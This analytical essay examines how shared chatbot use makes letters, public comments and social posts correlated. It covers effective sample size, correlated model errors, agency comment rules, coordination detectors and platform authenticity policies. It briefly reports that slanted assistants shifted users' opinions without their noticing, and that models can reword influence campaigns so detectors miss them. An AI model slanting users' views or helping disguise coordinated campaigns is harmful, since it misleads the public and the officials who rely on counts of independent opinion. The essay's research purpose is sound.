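| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 952 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

The effective number of independent letters cannot exceed $1/\rho$, because adding letters averages out the quirks of individual writers but not the influence they share. For a question on which opinion is evenly split, 20,000 independent answers would give a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, 100 would give about 10 points, and 10 would give about 31.

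The council still has letters from 20,000 residents, and that is the right number if it wants to know how many people wrote to oppose the road. The smaller number, 100, matters when the council treats the letters as evidence of something else, such as what people would think without the shared influence, or whether the road is a bad idea. The formula also doesn't correct for who chooses to write, so even 100 independent letters would be a poor sample of the town if they all came from its angriest residents.

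### Similar texts and similar opinions

The formula uses the correlation between people's opinions, and the similarity of their texts can't replace it. Change.org petitions had an average similarity of 0.583 even before the site added its drafting tool. Putting that figure into the formula would count hundreds of thousands of petitions on unrelated causes as fewer than two voices. Text similarity can also understate the correlation. If a popular video persuades a thousand people to oppose the bypass and each writes a letter unaided, the letters may differ a lot although the opinions share a source.

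How much a reader can learn from a pile of similar letters therefore depends on what the model contributed. If residents had already made up their minds and the model chose only the words, $\rho$ is the same as it would have been without the model, and each letter still represents one supporter. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, makes this argument about form letters. It holds that borrowed language is no reason to dismiss a comment, because companies and well-funded groups also pay professionals to draft theirs.

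If residents chose the side and the model supplied the reasons, the number of supporters is still accurate, but the arguments are repeats. Four hundred letters about traffic noise may amount to one argument, which the council needs to answer once. The letters also don't show that noise worries the town most, since some of those residents may care more about the newts and have sent the noise argument because it was in the draft and seemed reasonable.

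The count itself is inflated when the model chose the side. Suppose 700 residents ask a chatbot for an objection to the bypass and 300 ask only for a letter about it, and the chatbot writes all 1,000 letters against it. If the 300 would have split evenly after thinking it over, the council should have received 850 letters against and 150 in favor. The formula can't correct this error because it shows how much less certain a correlated count is, but not which way the common influence pushed it.

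Some of the 300 may come to believe what they sent, since experiments found that slanted assistants shifted people's opinions, though less than their writing. Those residents would then be real opponents of the road, and a fair poll would count them. Their agreement still adds no evidence that the road is a bad idea, because it all comes from one source.

### Majorities that share a mistake

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 73 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

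Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had labelled. Kohli took the majority human answer as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

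People share mistakes too. The equivalent figure for the human annotators on these examples was 5.8, so they were far from independent, though much more independent than the models.

Using models from several companies may not make the voices much more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a request. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models. Adding five weaker open models to the six leading ones helped more, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. If these results hold for questions about roads, residents who let chatbots decide whether the bypass is a good idea would give answers that are little more independent if they used different leading models.

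Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, and an invented example shows why. Suppose each resident is right about local traffic questions 60 percent of the time. On half the questions, they all repeat one chatbot, which is also right 60 percent of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. The correlation between their answers is 0.5, so the effective number is never more than two, but in a large crowd the majority is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, and 95 percent of people get them right, while the other half are misleading, and only 25 percent do. Each resident is still right 60 percent of the time and the correlation is almost the same, but the majority is right only half the time, less often than a single resident.

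Jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the bypass will reduce traffic in the town centre. Whether residents would rather have a park or a road is a matter of preference, and a thousand people who prefer the park aren't making a shared mistake. The council has to decide which kind of question it is asking before it can tell how much the correlation matters.

### Collective intelligence

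A related argument is that a crowd's value lies in its members' differences. In a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues cite research in which groups of people who reason differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. The average of separate guesses can also be close to the truth because their errors fall in different directions. Language models' answers cluster around a central, idealised response, so they lack the spread that makes averaging work. Sourati and colleagues also warn that models' mainstream slant can create an "illusion of consensus" that hides other views.

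The council would lose local knowledge. One resident knows that the proposed route floods in February, and another knows that ambulances use the lane it would close. If both accept a chatbot's three standard objections, the council may hear neither fact, and a thousand such letters could be less useful than ten based on what residents know themselves.

One objection is that too much variety makes coordination harder, as Sourati and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that a standard language can protect people who write in dialects that readers look down on. The argument is also about how well groups solve problems, which has little bearing on how many residents want a road. Finally, the evidence that models make text more alike is stronger for style than for ideas.

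A chatbot may add to what the council learns. Someone who would have written only "no to the bypass" might mention the ambulances if a chatbot asks why. The risk of misleading the council is greatest when the chatbot supplies the reasons without asking the writer for any.

### How US agencies treat volume

US federal agencies are supposed to answer the arguments in public comments, not tally them. According to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the law requires an agency to consider the relevant material in the comments it receives, and courts require it to show that it answered the significant ones. Cultural Heritage Partners' *writing adverse comments* (2026), a guide for people who oppose a rule, adds that agencies don't have to give an argument more weight because many people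 made it. According to the *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the government's main comment site, commenting is not a vote, and one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters.

Under this approach, repeated arguments from a shared model cause few legal problems, since the agency answers each argument once however many people sent it. The greater danger is that the agency overlooks a new and important point among thousands of polished but familiar ones. Summarising earlier research, Holm and Goodwin (2025) note in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that individuals already tend to contribute little new information through mass comments, while organised interests submit enormous comments to prepare for later lawsuits.

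Some people think numbers should count for something. Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, argued that agencies should take account of the values people express in mass comments. Many rules depend on values as well as technical facts, and ordinary people can comment on the values without a lawyer's help. ACUS said in 2021 that its advice did not address what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

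The number of comments may already matter in practice. The political scientist Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to address concerns about fairness to disadvantaged groups when more people raised them. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings to the specific requirements they addressed, and found no link between the side commenters took and whether the agency revised a requirement. The agency revised 62 percent of the requirements that drew at least one opposing comment and 68 percent of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a difference that could easily be chance. The two results are compatible, because an agency can discuss a popular concern at length without changing the rule.

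Counts included correlated voices well before chatbots. In another study, Judge-Lord found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80 percent of public comments. Most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which reflected the leanings of the groups that recruited them. The totals could therefore change because different organisations were campaigning, even if the public's views stayed the same.

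The totals can also be wrong. In 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed changes to the rules for federal grants, and reporters cited 500,000 comments as a measure of public interest. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, put the true figure at just over 164,000. The site's form had asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on another proposal, its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The site's operator removed the question in September 2026 but didn't correct the old totals. Counting the published comments isn't always more accurate, because some agencies leave out duplicates. The EPA may post one letter for thousands of identical ones.

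Very large comment totals are becoming more common. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that agencies published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007 and about 1.5 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of proposals attract most of the comments.

ACUS is studying how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, and how they buy and use AI for this work, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). ACUS asked the public for information in October 2026. The full conference is due to consider recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, and agencies won't have to follow them.

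Some agencies already use AI in ways that bring back tallying. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that labels each commenter as for, against or neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). This creates a legal risk because agencies must explain their reasoning, and it is generally impossible to trace how these systems reach a conclusion. If commenters also let a model choose their side, the agency will be using one model to count positions that another model chose.

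### What a recipient can do

A council or agency that receives 20,000 similar messages can group them by argument, contact some of the senders or survey the public, depending on what it wants to learn.

| Option | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Group messages by argument | Which points need an answer | Shows nothing about how many people sincerely hold each view |
| Contact a random sample of senders | Whether they sent the message, and what they thought before writing it | Misses everyone who didn't write, and some senders won't reply or remember |
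| Survey a random sample of residents | How many people support the road | Costs money, and produces few new arguments |

Grouping comments is the natural choice for an agency whose legal duty is to answer arguments. In 2021, ACUS recommended that agencies share a tool for finding duplicates, and said they could post one example of identical comments online as long as their reported totals include every copy. Such tools miss a chatbot's rewordings, so agencies also need one that compares meaning. Fan and Yao used a language model to decide which requirement each comment addressed. Its decisions agreed closely with those of human readers, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

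A council that contacts senders to check for false names could also ask whether they opposed the road before opening the chatbot, and which of the letter's reasons matters most to them. With 400 replies, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of senders who already opposed the road. That estimate would probably be too high, because most people whose opinions a slanted assistant had shifted did not notice the slant.

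A survey is the best way to measure public support, because the researchers choose the respondents, who answer without a chatbot's draft. A random sample of 400 residents would show the town's current opinion to within about five points, regardless of how many letters had arrived or who wrote them. But many respondents will have thought little about the road, and few will know about the February floods. Their answers may also depend on how the question describes the road.

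The council could also avoid some of the problem by changing its form. If residents ticked a box for their position before they reached the space for comments, the council would have a record of their views separate from any text a model wrote. A question about how the road would affect their day would prompt them for details a chatbot can't supply. Residents could still ask the chatbot which box to tick, but they would at least be aware that they were asking it.

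## How coordination detectors treat strangers who share a model

Social media platforms have to judge millions of posts as they arrive, so platforms and researchers look for campaigns with software that finds accounts whose behavior is unusually similar. Strangers who write with the same chatbot produce similar text. Whether the software wrongly flags them as a campaign depends on how it compares texts and what else it checks.

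### From posts to suspects

Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied a typical coordination-detection method to 793,000 videos about the 2024 US presidential election, which about 238,000 accounts posted that August and September.

The researchers first collected traces, or records of what each account did. These included the order of the hashtags in its captions, when it posted, the websites it linked to, the words spoken in its videos, and its replies to other users.

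They then linked accounts with similar traces. For most traces, they gave each account a list of numbers, one for each hashtag sequence, website or five-minute time slot, and compared the lists by cosine similarity. A weighting called TF-IDF makes rare items count for more. In its usual form, an item that an account uses $c$ times, and that $n$ of $N$ accounts use at all, gets the weight

$$w=c\,\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

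Among 10,000 accounts, a hashtag sequence that 5,000 of them use has a weight of 0.69 per use, and one that only ten use has a weight of 6.9. Two accounts that each use several sequences will look much more alike if they share the rare one than if they share the common one.

The third step prunes the network to its densest part. The researchers scored accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with strong links to other high-scoring accounts:

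$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between accounts $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ is a constant for the whole network. For hashtags, the researchers kept only accounts above the 98th percentile. For posting times, they removed the weaker links first.

Finally, they inspected the surviving clusters by hand, looking for signs such as matching usernames and profile pictures. The hashtag trace for August left 68 accounts, each linked to all the others. Their usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and the accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. Strangers with similar habits would be very unlikely to match in all these ways.

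Inspection also cleared a cluster of users whom the trace based on video replies had picked out because they argued a lot with their political opponents. Luceri and colleagues concluded that these were ordinary partisans, because their posting times, profiles and links did not match and their scripts did not repeat one another. If those users had written their scripts with the same chatbot, the scripts might have been too alike to count as evidence that the users were acting independently.

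### The text step

The researchers transcribed the speech in the videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. They removed punctuation, web addresses and very common words, discarded texts shorter than four words, and embedded the rest with stsb-xlm-r-multilingual. They linked two accounts if texts they had posted within one day of each other had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The strength of a link was the average similarity of all the matching texts. They treated written comments in the same way.

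The text comparison step has no equivalent of TF-IDF, which gives little weight to a hashtag that half the accounts use. If a chatbot gives half the authors the same stock phrases, those phrases raise the score of every pair that shares them.

Text similarity gave no useful clusters on TikTok. The network of transcripts stayed dense even after strict pruning, because people often reused the same clips from rallies and news programmes. Comment similarity grouped people who had strong opinions or had watched the same videos. Common influences produced these links even without a shared language model.

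Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) changed this step in the published version of *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, which adds October and covers 1.35 million videos. They linked two accounts only if, at least twice, the accounts had posted videos in the same second with a transcript similarity of exactly 1. The new rule found 102 accounts in August and 42 in September. Many of the September videos appeared to use an AI imitation of a candidate's voice. Written comments still produced no evidence of a campaign. The rule that worked therefore detects simultaneous copying, which is much narrower than resemblance.

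### How a shared model weakens the main assumption

The method assumes that very high similarity can reveal coordination when that similarity is unlikely to arise without anyone organising it. Luceri and colleagues mention major events as one cause of unorganised similarity. A shared language model is another, and unlike a news story, which fades, it influences what people write for as long as they keep using it.

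Some definitions treat similarity itself as coordination. Cinelli and colleagues, following earlier work, define coordination as "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users. By that definition, a thousand residents who write letters with the same chatbot are coordinated if observers don't expect the letters to be alike.

Suppose 10,000 people each publish one text about the same topic on the same day. They form 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If 20 percent of the pairs pass the similarity threshold, the software will draw about 10 million links, connecting each author to about 2,000 others on average, even though nobody organised a campaign.

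The 20 percent is only an illustration. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of model answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas, and 20 percent of those pairs scored above 0.8. The TikTok study used a different embedding model and threshold, so the share there could be much higher or lower. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, a threshold of 0.7 would let through 54 percent of such pairs, which would mean 27 million links.

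The one-day window removes many links if people write at different times. If the 10,000 texts arrive at random over a 30-day consultation, about 6.6 percent of pairs fall within a day of each other. This leaves about 655,000 links, or an average of 131 per author.

Pruning by percentile doesn't solve the problem, because the top 2 percent of 10,000 authors is 200 people whether or not a campaign exists. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 of the authors use the same chatbot, and 60 percent of the pairs among them pass the threshold, compared with 20 percent of all other pairs. Each chatbot user will have about 2,800 links, and everyone else about 2,000. If the links otherwise fall at random, the 200 most central authors will all be chatbot users, and only manual inspection can clear them.

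Other researchers set stricter limits. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, used the same embedding model and one-day window on posts from X, Facebook and Telegram, but with a threshold of 0.95. They then kept only the most central 0.5 percent of accounts. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, compared the words accounts used and kept only the most similar 0.001 percent of pairs. In the example, that would leave about 500 links out of 50 million pairs.

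Such limits protect most strangers, but none of these researchers set them by measuring how alike uncoordinated users of a shared model are. Mannocci and colleagues found in their survey that researchers usually pick thresholds arbitrarily, and that the field lacks null models, which would estimate how much similarity to expect without coordination. They also warn against reusing a standard threshold on new data. A threshold that once suited a platform could become unsuitable as more people write with chatbots.

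### What the other traces add

Text alone can't separate fake accounts, a form letter and a shared model, so detectors have to rely on the other traces. The table shows the typical pattern for each case.

| Trace | Fake accounts | Form letter | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting time | Often within minutes of one another, again and again | A burst after the group's appeal | Independent, apart from peaks after news |
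| Links | Often to the same little-known site | To the group's page | Whatever each resident or her chatbot adds |
| Account creation | Often in batches | At unrelated times | At unrelated times |
| Control | One operator | Each supporter | Each resident |

Of the public traces, repeated synchronised posting is the best for clearing strangers of suspected coordination. A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute slots. If 10,000 people each post ten times at random moments, about 2,700 of the 50 million pairs will share at least two slots by chance. The chance that any pair shares five is below one in 10,000. Real coincidences are more common because people tend to post at the same times of day, but a chatbot that only drafts text doesn't add to them.

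Shared links are a less reliable way to tell the cases apart. In the TikTok study, 16 accounts sent viewers to the same website, which promoted a film associated with one of the candidates. But supporters who sign a form letter may also share a link, and a chatbot could recommend the same official page to thousands of people who have never been in contact.

Mannocci and colleagues describe a method that looks for bursts of new accounts, because operators tend to create campaign accounts in batches. Bursts also happen for innocent reasons. For example, if the council requires residents to register before commenting on the bypass, most of them will create their accounts in the same few weeks.

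Who controls the accounts is the decisive fact, but outsiders rarely see it. Platforms have data the public lacks, such as login records, that could show that one person runs many accounts. Those records would distinguish fake accounts from real residents, whether the residents sent a form letter or wrote with the same model. Only evidence of an organiser would then distinguish the two groups of residents.

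These traces are also useful only when people act more than once. Elmas and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than five different items of a given kind, such as hashtags or retweeted accounts, and Cinus and colleagues' link analysis excluded anyone who had shared fewer than ten different links. These detectors are therefore fairly unlikely to flag someone who posts about the bypass once, and more likely to flag someone who posts every day with a chatbot's help. A council that gets one letter from each resident can't look for repeated behavior, so it has little more than the text to judge by.

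These methods easily find form letters. Among 4.5 million posts on X about the war between Israel and Hamas, Elmas and colleagues identified 11 coordinated groups totalling 541 accounts. One group had all posted the same call for de-escalation, with a link to a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that had promoted it openly. These accounts had written almost nothing else but retweeted heavily, so the researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that some were bots. Another group was mostly accounts that shared posts from their own religious community, the Ahmadiyya Muslims.

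Coordination alone would not make either group deceptive. Cinelli and colleagues note that researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating exceptional coordination as malicious, which is dangerous if chatbots can also produce exceptional similarity.

### Campaigns that change their wording

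Language models also make real campaigns harder to find, because an operator can have a model write each message from scratch. Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, calls this "PromptPasta", a play on "copypasta", internet slang for text that people copy and paste.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well coordination detectors work in *TeleTwin*. Because it is almost impossible to know which real accounts belong to a campaign, they invented groups of 5 to 20 channels that spread fictional claims among ordinary posts. They added these to a collection of real messages from Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast to subscribers, but didn't post anything to Telegram itself.

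Software that looks for identical text found the copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance when every channel had its own wording. Detectors that rely on links or timing worked only on campaigns that left those traces. Using embeddings to compare meaning worked much better and found every campaign whose channels repeated their claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

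Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel made one vague claim a day in its own style, typically fewer than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6 percent of the real channels, compared with at most 0.3 percent for the more active campaigns.

The detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the channels that collect and relay open-source reports about the conflict, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are rough. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged were those that already resembled one another, for example because they relayed the same news agencies. People who rely on the same chatbot could be wrongly flagged for a similar reason.

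A detector's designer has to risk either flagging strangers or missing campaigns. The 2026 TikTok rule, which requires identical speech in the same second, should almost never flag strangers, but it would miss a campaign that reworded its scripts. A looser rule might catch that campaign but also flag many people who merely share a source.

Checking whether a machine wrote the text doesn't solve this problem. Cinus and colleagues found that coordinated accounts used significantly more AI-generated text than other accounts on Telegram, but less on Facebook.

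### A crowd in which everyone uses one model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which one language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, wrote for 100 channels, imitating a different real channel for each. Another 20 channels republished real messages from governments and state media. No organiser connected the 100 channels, but they reacted to much of the same news and to one another's posts.

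The detector scores a channel by how often its posts match those of other channels, adjusted for how much each one posts. The typical score was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times as high. When the researchers added a campaign, the detector could catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels only by also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 innocent ones.

The table applies the error rates from *TeleTwin* to an invented platform with 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to a campaign. The detector catches 40 of the 50 in every row.

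| Situation | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts, active campaign | At most 30 | At least 57% |
| Real posts, quiet campaign | About 1,650 | 2.4% |
| Posts written by one model | About 5,100 to 6,000 | Less than 1% |

The last row is an extreme case because all 100 channels used the same model, while real crowds mix several models with unaided writing. The simulated channels also wrote about the conflict roughly twice as often as the real ones, which made them more like one another. The campaign's channels published far more ordinary posts than in the earlier test, so their claims were harder to spot. Antonakaki and Ioannidis still see the result as a warning that campaigns will stand out less as more ordinary content comes from language models.

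Some of the innocent channels picked up the campaign's claims from channels they followed. In the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 of them restated those claims in their own posts, and 11 of these were among the 64 to 66 innocent channels that the detector flagged. The campaign had influenced them, but they hadn't joined it, and comparing the meaning of posts can't show the difference.

The campaign's channels are a small example of an organised network of AI agents. The same model wrote for them and for the innocent channels, but only the campaign's channels had an assigned message. Researchers have also documented such networks outside simulations, where automated accounts post text from language models. A network like this is coordinated even if no two of its messages are alike, because one operator gives the agents a common goal. It would also be coordinated if the agents agreed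 on a plan by exchanging messages, whether or not an operator had told them to.

When ten thousand residents each have an agent submit a comment, each agent answers to its own resident, and nobody has given the agents a common goal. But their comments could look more suspicious than letters the residents had sent themselves. If the residents use the same product and it runs scheduled tasks on the hour, thousands of comments could arrive in the same minute, so their timing would no longer be evidence that the residents acted independently.

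### Measuring false accusations

None of these studies measured how often a detector flags real people as coordinated when they only happen to share a model. The closest figure is the 62 to 72 channels out of 120 in the simulation, but people did not write those posts. Mannocci and colleagues describe coordinated behavior that is authentic, spontaneous and harmless as "completely unstudied".

The usual ways of checking a detector can't reliably show whether it wrongly flags innocent chatbot users. Some researchers test theirs on accounts that platforms have already linked to influence operations, which shows only whether the detector finds known campaigns. Others inspect the results by hand. Two people did this independently for the 2026 version of the TikTok study and agreed almost completely, but both could still be wrong. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge the risk of labelling legitimate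 activism as inauthentic, and chose strict limits partly for that reason.

Existing data would allow a first test, because Change.org's drafting tool launched in three countries before it reached Australia. Researchers could run the text step on petitions from all four countries, matched for length, and count the pairs that pass the threshold before and after the first launch. Nobody organised the tool's users, so any rise in the first three countries beyond the rise in Australia would consist of false links.

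Researchers could test the whole method by asking volunteers to post about the same question from their own accounts for several weeks, with a random half using a chatbot. They would mix these posts with those of a staged campaign and give them to the detector and to inspectors who don't know which posts are which. Comparing the shares of chatbot users and unaided writers wrongly flagged as coordinated would show how much using a chatbot adds to the risk.

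The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different proportions of chatbot users, because whether a detector flags someone depends on how many others write alike. They would also need many separate groups. If the detector flagged none of 300 chatbot users, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent, provided the results were independent. But detectors flag people in clusters, so 300 users in one group might provide little more evidence than a single test.

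## What platform authenticity rules say, and could say

If a detector flags strangers who happen to use the same chatbot, the platform still has to decide whether they broke a rule. They usually haven't broken the main authenticity rules, because companies wrote those for operators who run several accounts or hide who they are. The rules on spam and automation are worded more loosely, so a resident who uses a chatbot to post about the bypass has more reason to worry about them.

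### Meta's rule and its history

Facebook, now Meta, coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" around 2018. According to the legal scholar evelyn douek's Slate article *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), the company had planned to use "activity" instead of "behavior" but changed the word because the initials would have been CIA.

Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers deception by a network of "inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals". Assets include accounts, Pages and groups. The policy applies only if the network aims to deceive Meta or its users, or to get around Meta's other rules. Coordinated inauthentic behavior is a more sophisticated form, in which false identities are central and the operators try to avoid detection or appear authentic.

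A thousand residents who post a chatbot's objections under their own names meet none of these conditions. Their accounts are real, each resident controls her own, and none of them is lying about who she is.

An earlier version came closer to covering them. In 2019, Facebook gave inauthentic behavior its own section, which prohibited using accounts or Pages, even real ones, to mislead people about things such as the popularity of content or its "source or origin". Someone who passed off a chatbot's letter as her own work was arguably misleading people about its source. But *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, by Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, describes the problem as campaigns that hide the organisation behind them, look more popular or trustworthy than they are, or evade enforcement. He added that most of what such campaigns post would be acceptable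 political speech if it came from authentic audiences.

Meta later limited the rule to inauthentic assets and described particular tactics, such as using a network of these assets to make content look popular. Its latest revision deleted those tactics, along with deception about popularity, purpose and ownership. The rule now lists only deception about the identity or origin of an audience, or of whoever the accounts represent. Meta's change log gives no dates, but Meta had adopted the new wording by March 2026. The revision also dropped the requirement that a coordinated operation mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so the term no longer excludes purely commercial operations.

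The deletion of popularity matters most here, since a thousand similar posts can make an opinion look more widespread and more independent than it is. But the rule never covered that effect on its own, because it applied only when somebody was using accounts to mislead. The advertising version of Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* still forbids advertisers to use inauthentic assets to deceive people about popularity.

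Meta rarely labels activity as coordinated. In the second half of 2025, it acted against about 1.8 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide and removed one coordinated network that targeted the European Economic Area.

### How other platforms word their rules

X's *Authenticity* (2025) treats one person with many accounts differently from many people with one account each. One person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, but may not use them to post "substantially similar or identical content", except in translation. People may coordinate "authentically" with others to support or oppose a cause, so a form-letter campaign by real supporters is acceptable in principle. X separately bans "repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical posts", which it calls "Copypasta".

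TikTok's guidelines, reproduced in full in its *Terms of Service Report* (2026) to California's attorney general, prohibit covert influence operations, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people and steer public discussion. One example is "accounts coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue", which could apply to people posting under their real names if they hide that they are coordinating. TikTok also bans automation that runs many accounts or sends repetitive content, and bots that write fake reviews or comments.

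Like Meta, TikTok used to mention popularity in its rules. *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) included misleading people about an account's popularity in its definition of a covert influence operation, but TikTok's later definition leaves this out. New guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, but *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, from the automated policy tracker ConductAtlas, lists substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

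Reddit's rule comes closest to addressing who wrote the words. AI Creator Ops' *Creator Ops Brief* summarises a Reddit help page as generally allowing AI content, subject to each community's rules, but prohibiting content that presents itself as human-generated. Yet Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), which quotes the news site TechCrunch, reports that using AI to write posts or comments is not against Reddit's policies. Both can be true if a post breaks the rule only by claiming a human author. On that reading, a resident who ends a chatbot's post with "every word of this is mine" would break the rule, and one who doesn't mention the chatbot probably wouldn't.

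Individual Reddit communities can be stricter. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that the number of communities with rules about AI almost doubled within a year, though such rules were still fairly uncommon. Larger communities and those about art or celebrities were more likely to have them, and social support groups were less likely. Most of the rules were about images.

YouTube and LinkedIn mainly restrict volume and automation. In July 2025, YouTube clarified a policy on mass-produced and repetitive videos that affects whether a channel can earn money, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta to crackdown on ‘unoriginal’ content*. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids using bots or other unauthorised automation to post, comment or drive inauthentic engagement. Neither company bans a script or post just because a chatbot wrote it, and LinkedIn began offering its own AI drafting tool in 2023.

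### A thousand residents under these rules

The table applies the rules' main elements to a resident who copies a chatbot's text into her own account.

| Element | Where it matters | Does she meet it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | Meta, X | No, she runs only her own account | An AI agent posts for her and thousands of others |
| False identity | Meta, X, TikTok | No | The chatbot invents a persona, such as a local nurse, and she adopts it |
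| Deception | All of them, in different forms | Usually not | She claims to have written the text herself |
| Duplication | X's spam rule, Meta's ranking | Not by wording, possibly by meaning | She posts the same text again and again |
| Automation | X, TikTok, Reddit, LinkedIn | No, because she posts it by hand | She lets software post or reply for her |

The duplication row is the least certain. "Repeatedly posting" most naturally describes one account posting the same thing over and over. But copypasta usually means text that many people copy, and in August 2020 the company, then called Twitter, said it might limit the visibility of phrases that many accounts had copied and pasted. X could therefore apply the clause to people who each post once. X doesn't define "nearly identical", so chatbot drafts would be safe if it compares wording but less so if it compares meaning.

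Rules on automation could affect residents who use AI agents. X's rules for developers require automated accounts to carry a label and name their operator, and an app needs X's approval before it posts AI-generated replies. Apps may not post identical content across several accounts. If ten thousand residents let the same agent publish an identical objection to the bypass, the agent's developer could break that rule even if the residents have never met. X also holds users responsible for the apps they authorise.

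Enforcement can still affect a resident who has broken no rule. When X detects suspicious levels of activity, it may lock an account until the owner gives a phone number or solves a puzzle. TikTok's software looks for content that resembles posts the company has already found to break its rules, and can send that content for further review. If a covert campaign used the same chatbot as the residents and TikTok removed the campaign's posts, the software might then flag the residents' posts too.

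Human moderators review the doubtful cases. But more than 96 percent of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed in 2024 had received no views, so if the software makes a mistake, the author may be the only person who could notice.

### Real people with supplied words

Platforms had to deal with real people posting somebody else's text before chatbots were common. In September 2020 Twitter and Facebook suspended and removed accounts associated with Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the US conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. The Washington Post had reported that teenagers, some of them paid, were using their own accounts to post lines from a shared document, changing the beginnings and endings to vary the messages. Most of the messages replied to news posts, and they generally cast doubt on the election or played down Covid-19.

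Campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post for them. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*, objected that platforms respond inconsistently to this practice, and sometimes don't respond at all. Facebook's final decision in the case depended on more than supplied text. In October it banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that had run the work, after finding that the firm had used fake accounts.

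Twitter and Facebook reached opposite decisions in two other cases from 2020 that involved identical text. Staff on Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign tweeted the same messages, and Twitter suspended 70 accounts for platform manipulation. On Facebook, 14 large and supposedly independent pages promoted the conservative site the Daily Wire by posting the same articles with the same text at the same time. Facebook decided that this was not coordinated inauthentic behavior because the accounts were not fake, according to Slate, although it later admitted that the pages had broken its branded content rules.

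The teenagers and the residents are all real people posting words they didn't write, and small variations in the wording hide the common origin. But Turning Point Action chose the teenagers' message and led the effort, and the posts didn't mention its role. Nobody chose the residents' message or organised them. An organisation repeating this today could give its recruits a prompt instead of a document, and their posts would then look much like the residents'. TikTok's rule on secret coordination would still apply to the recruits, but a moderator would need the instructions or a witness to prove the coordination.

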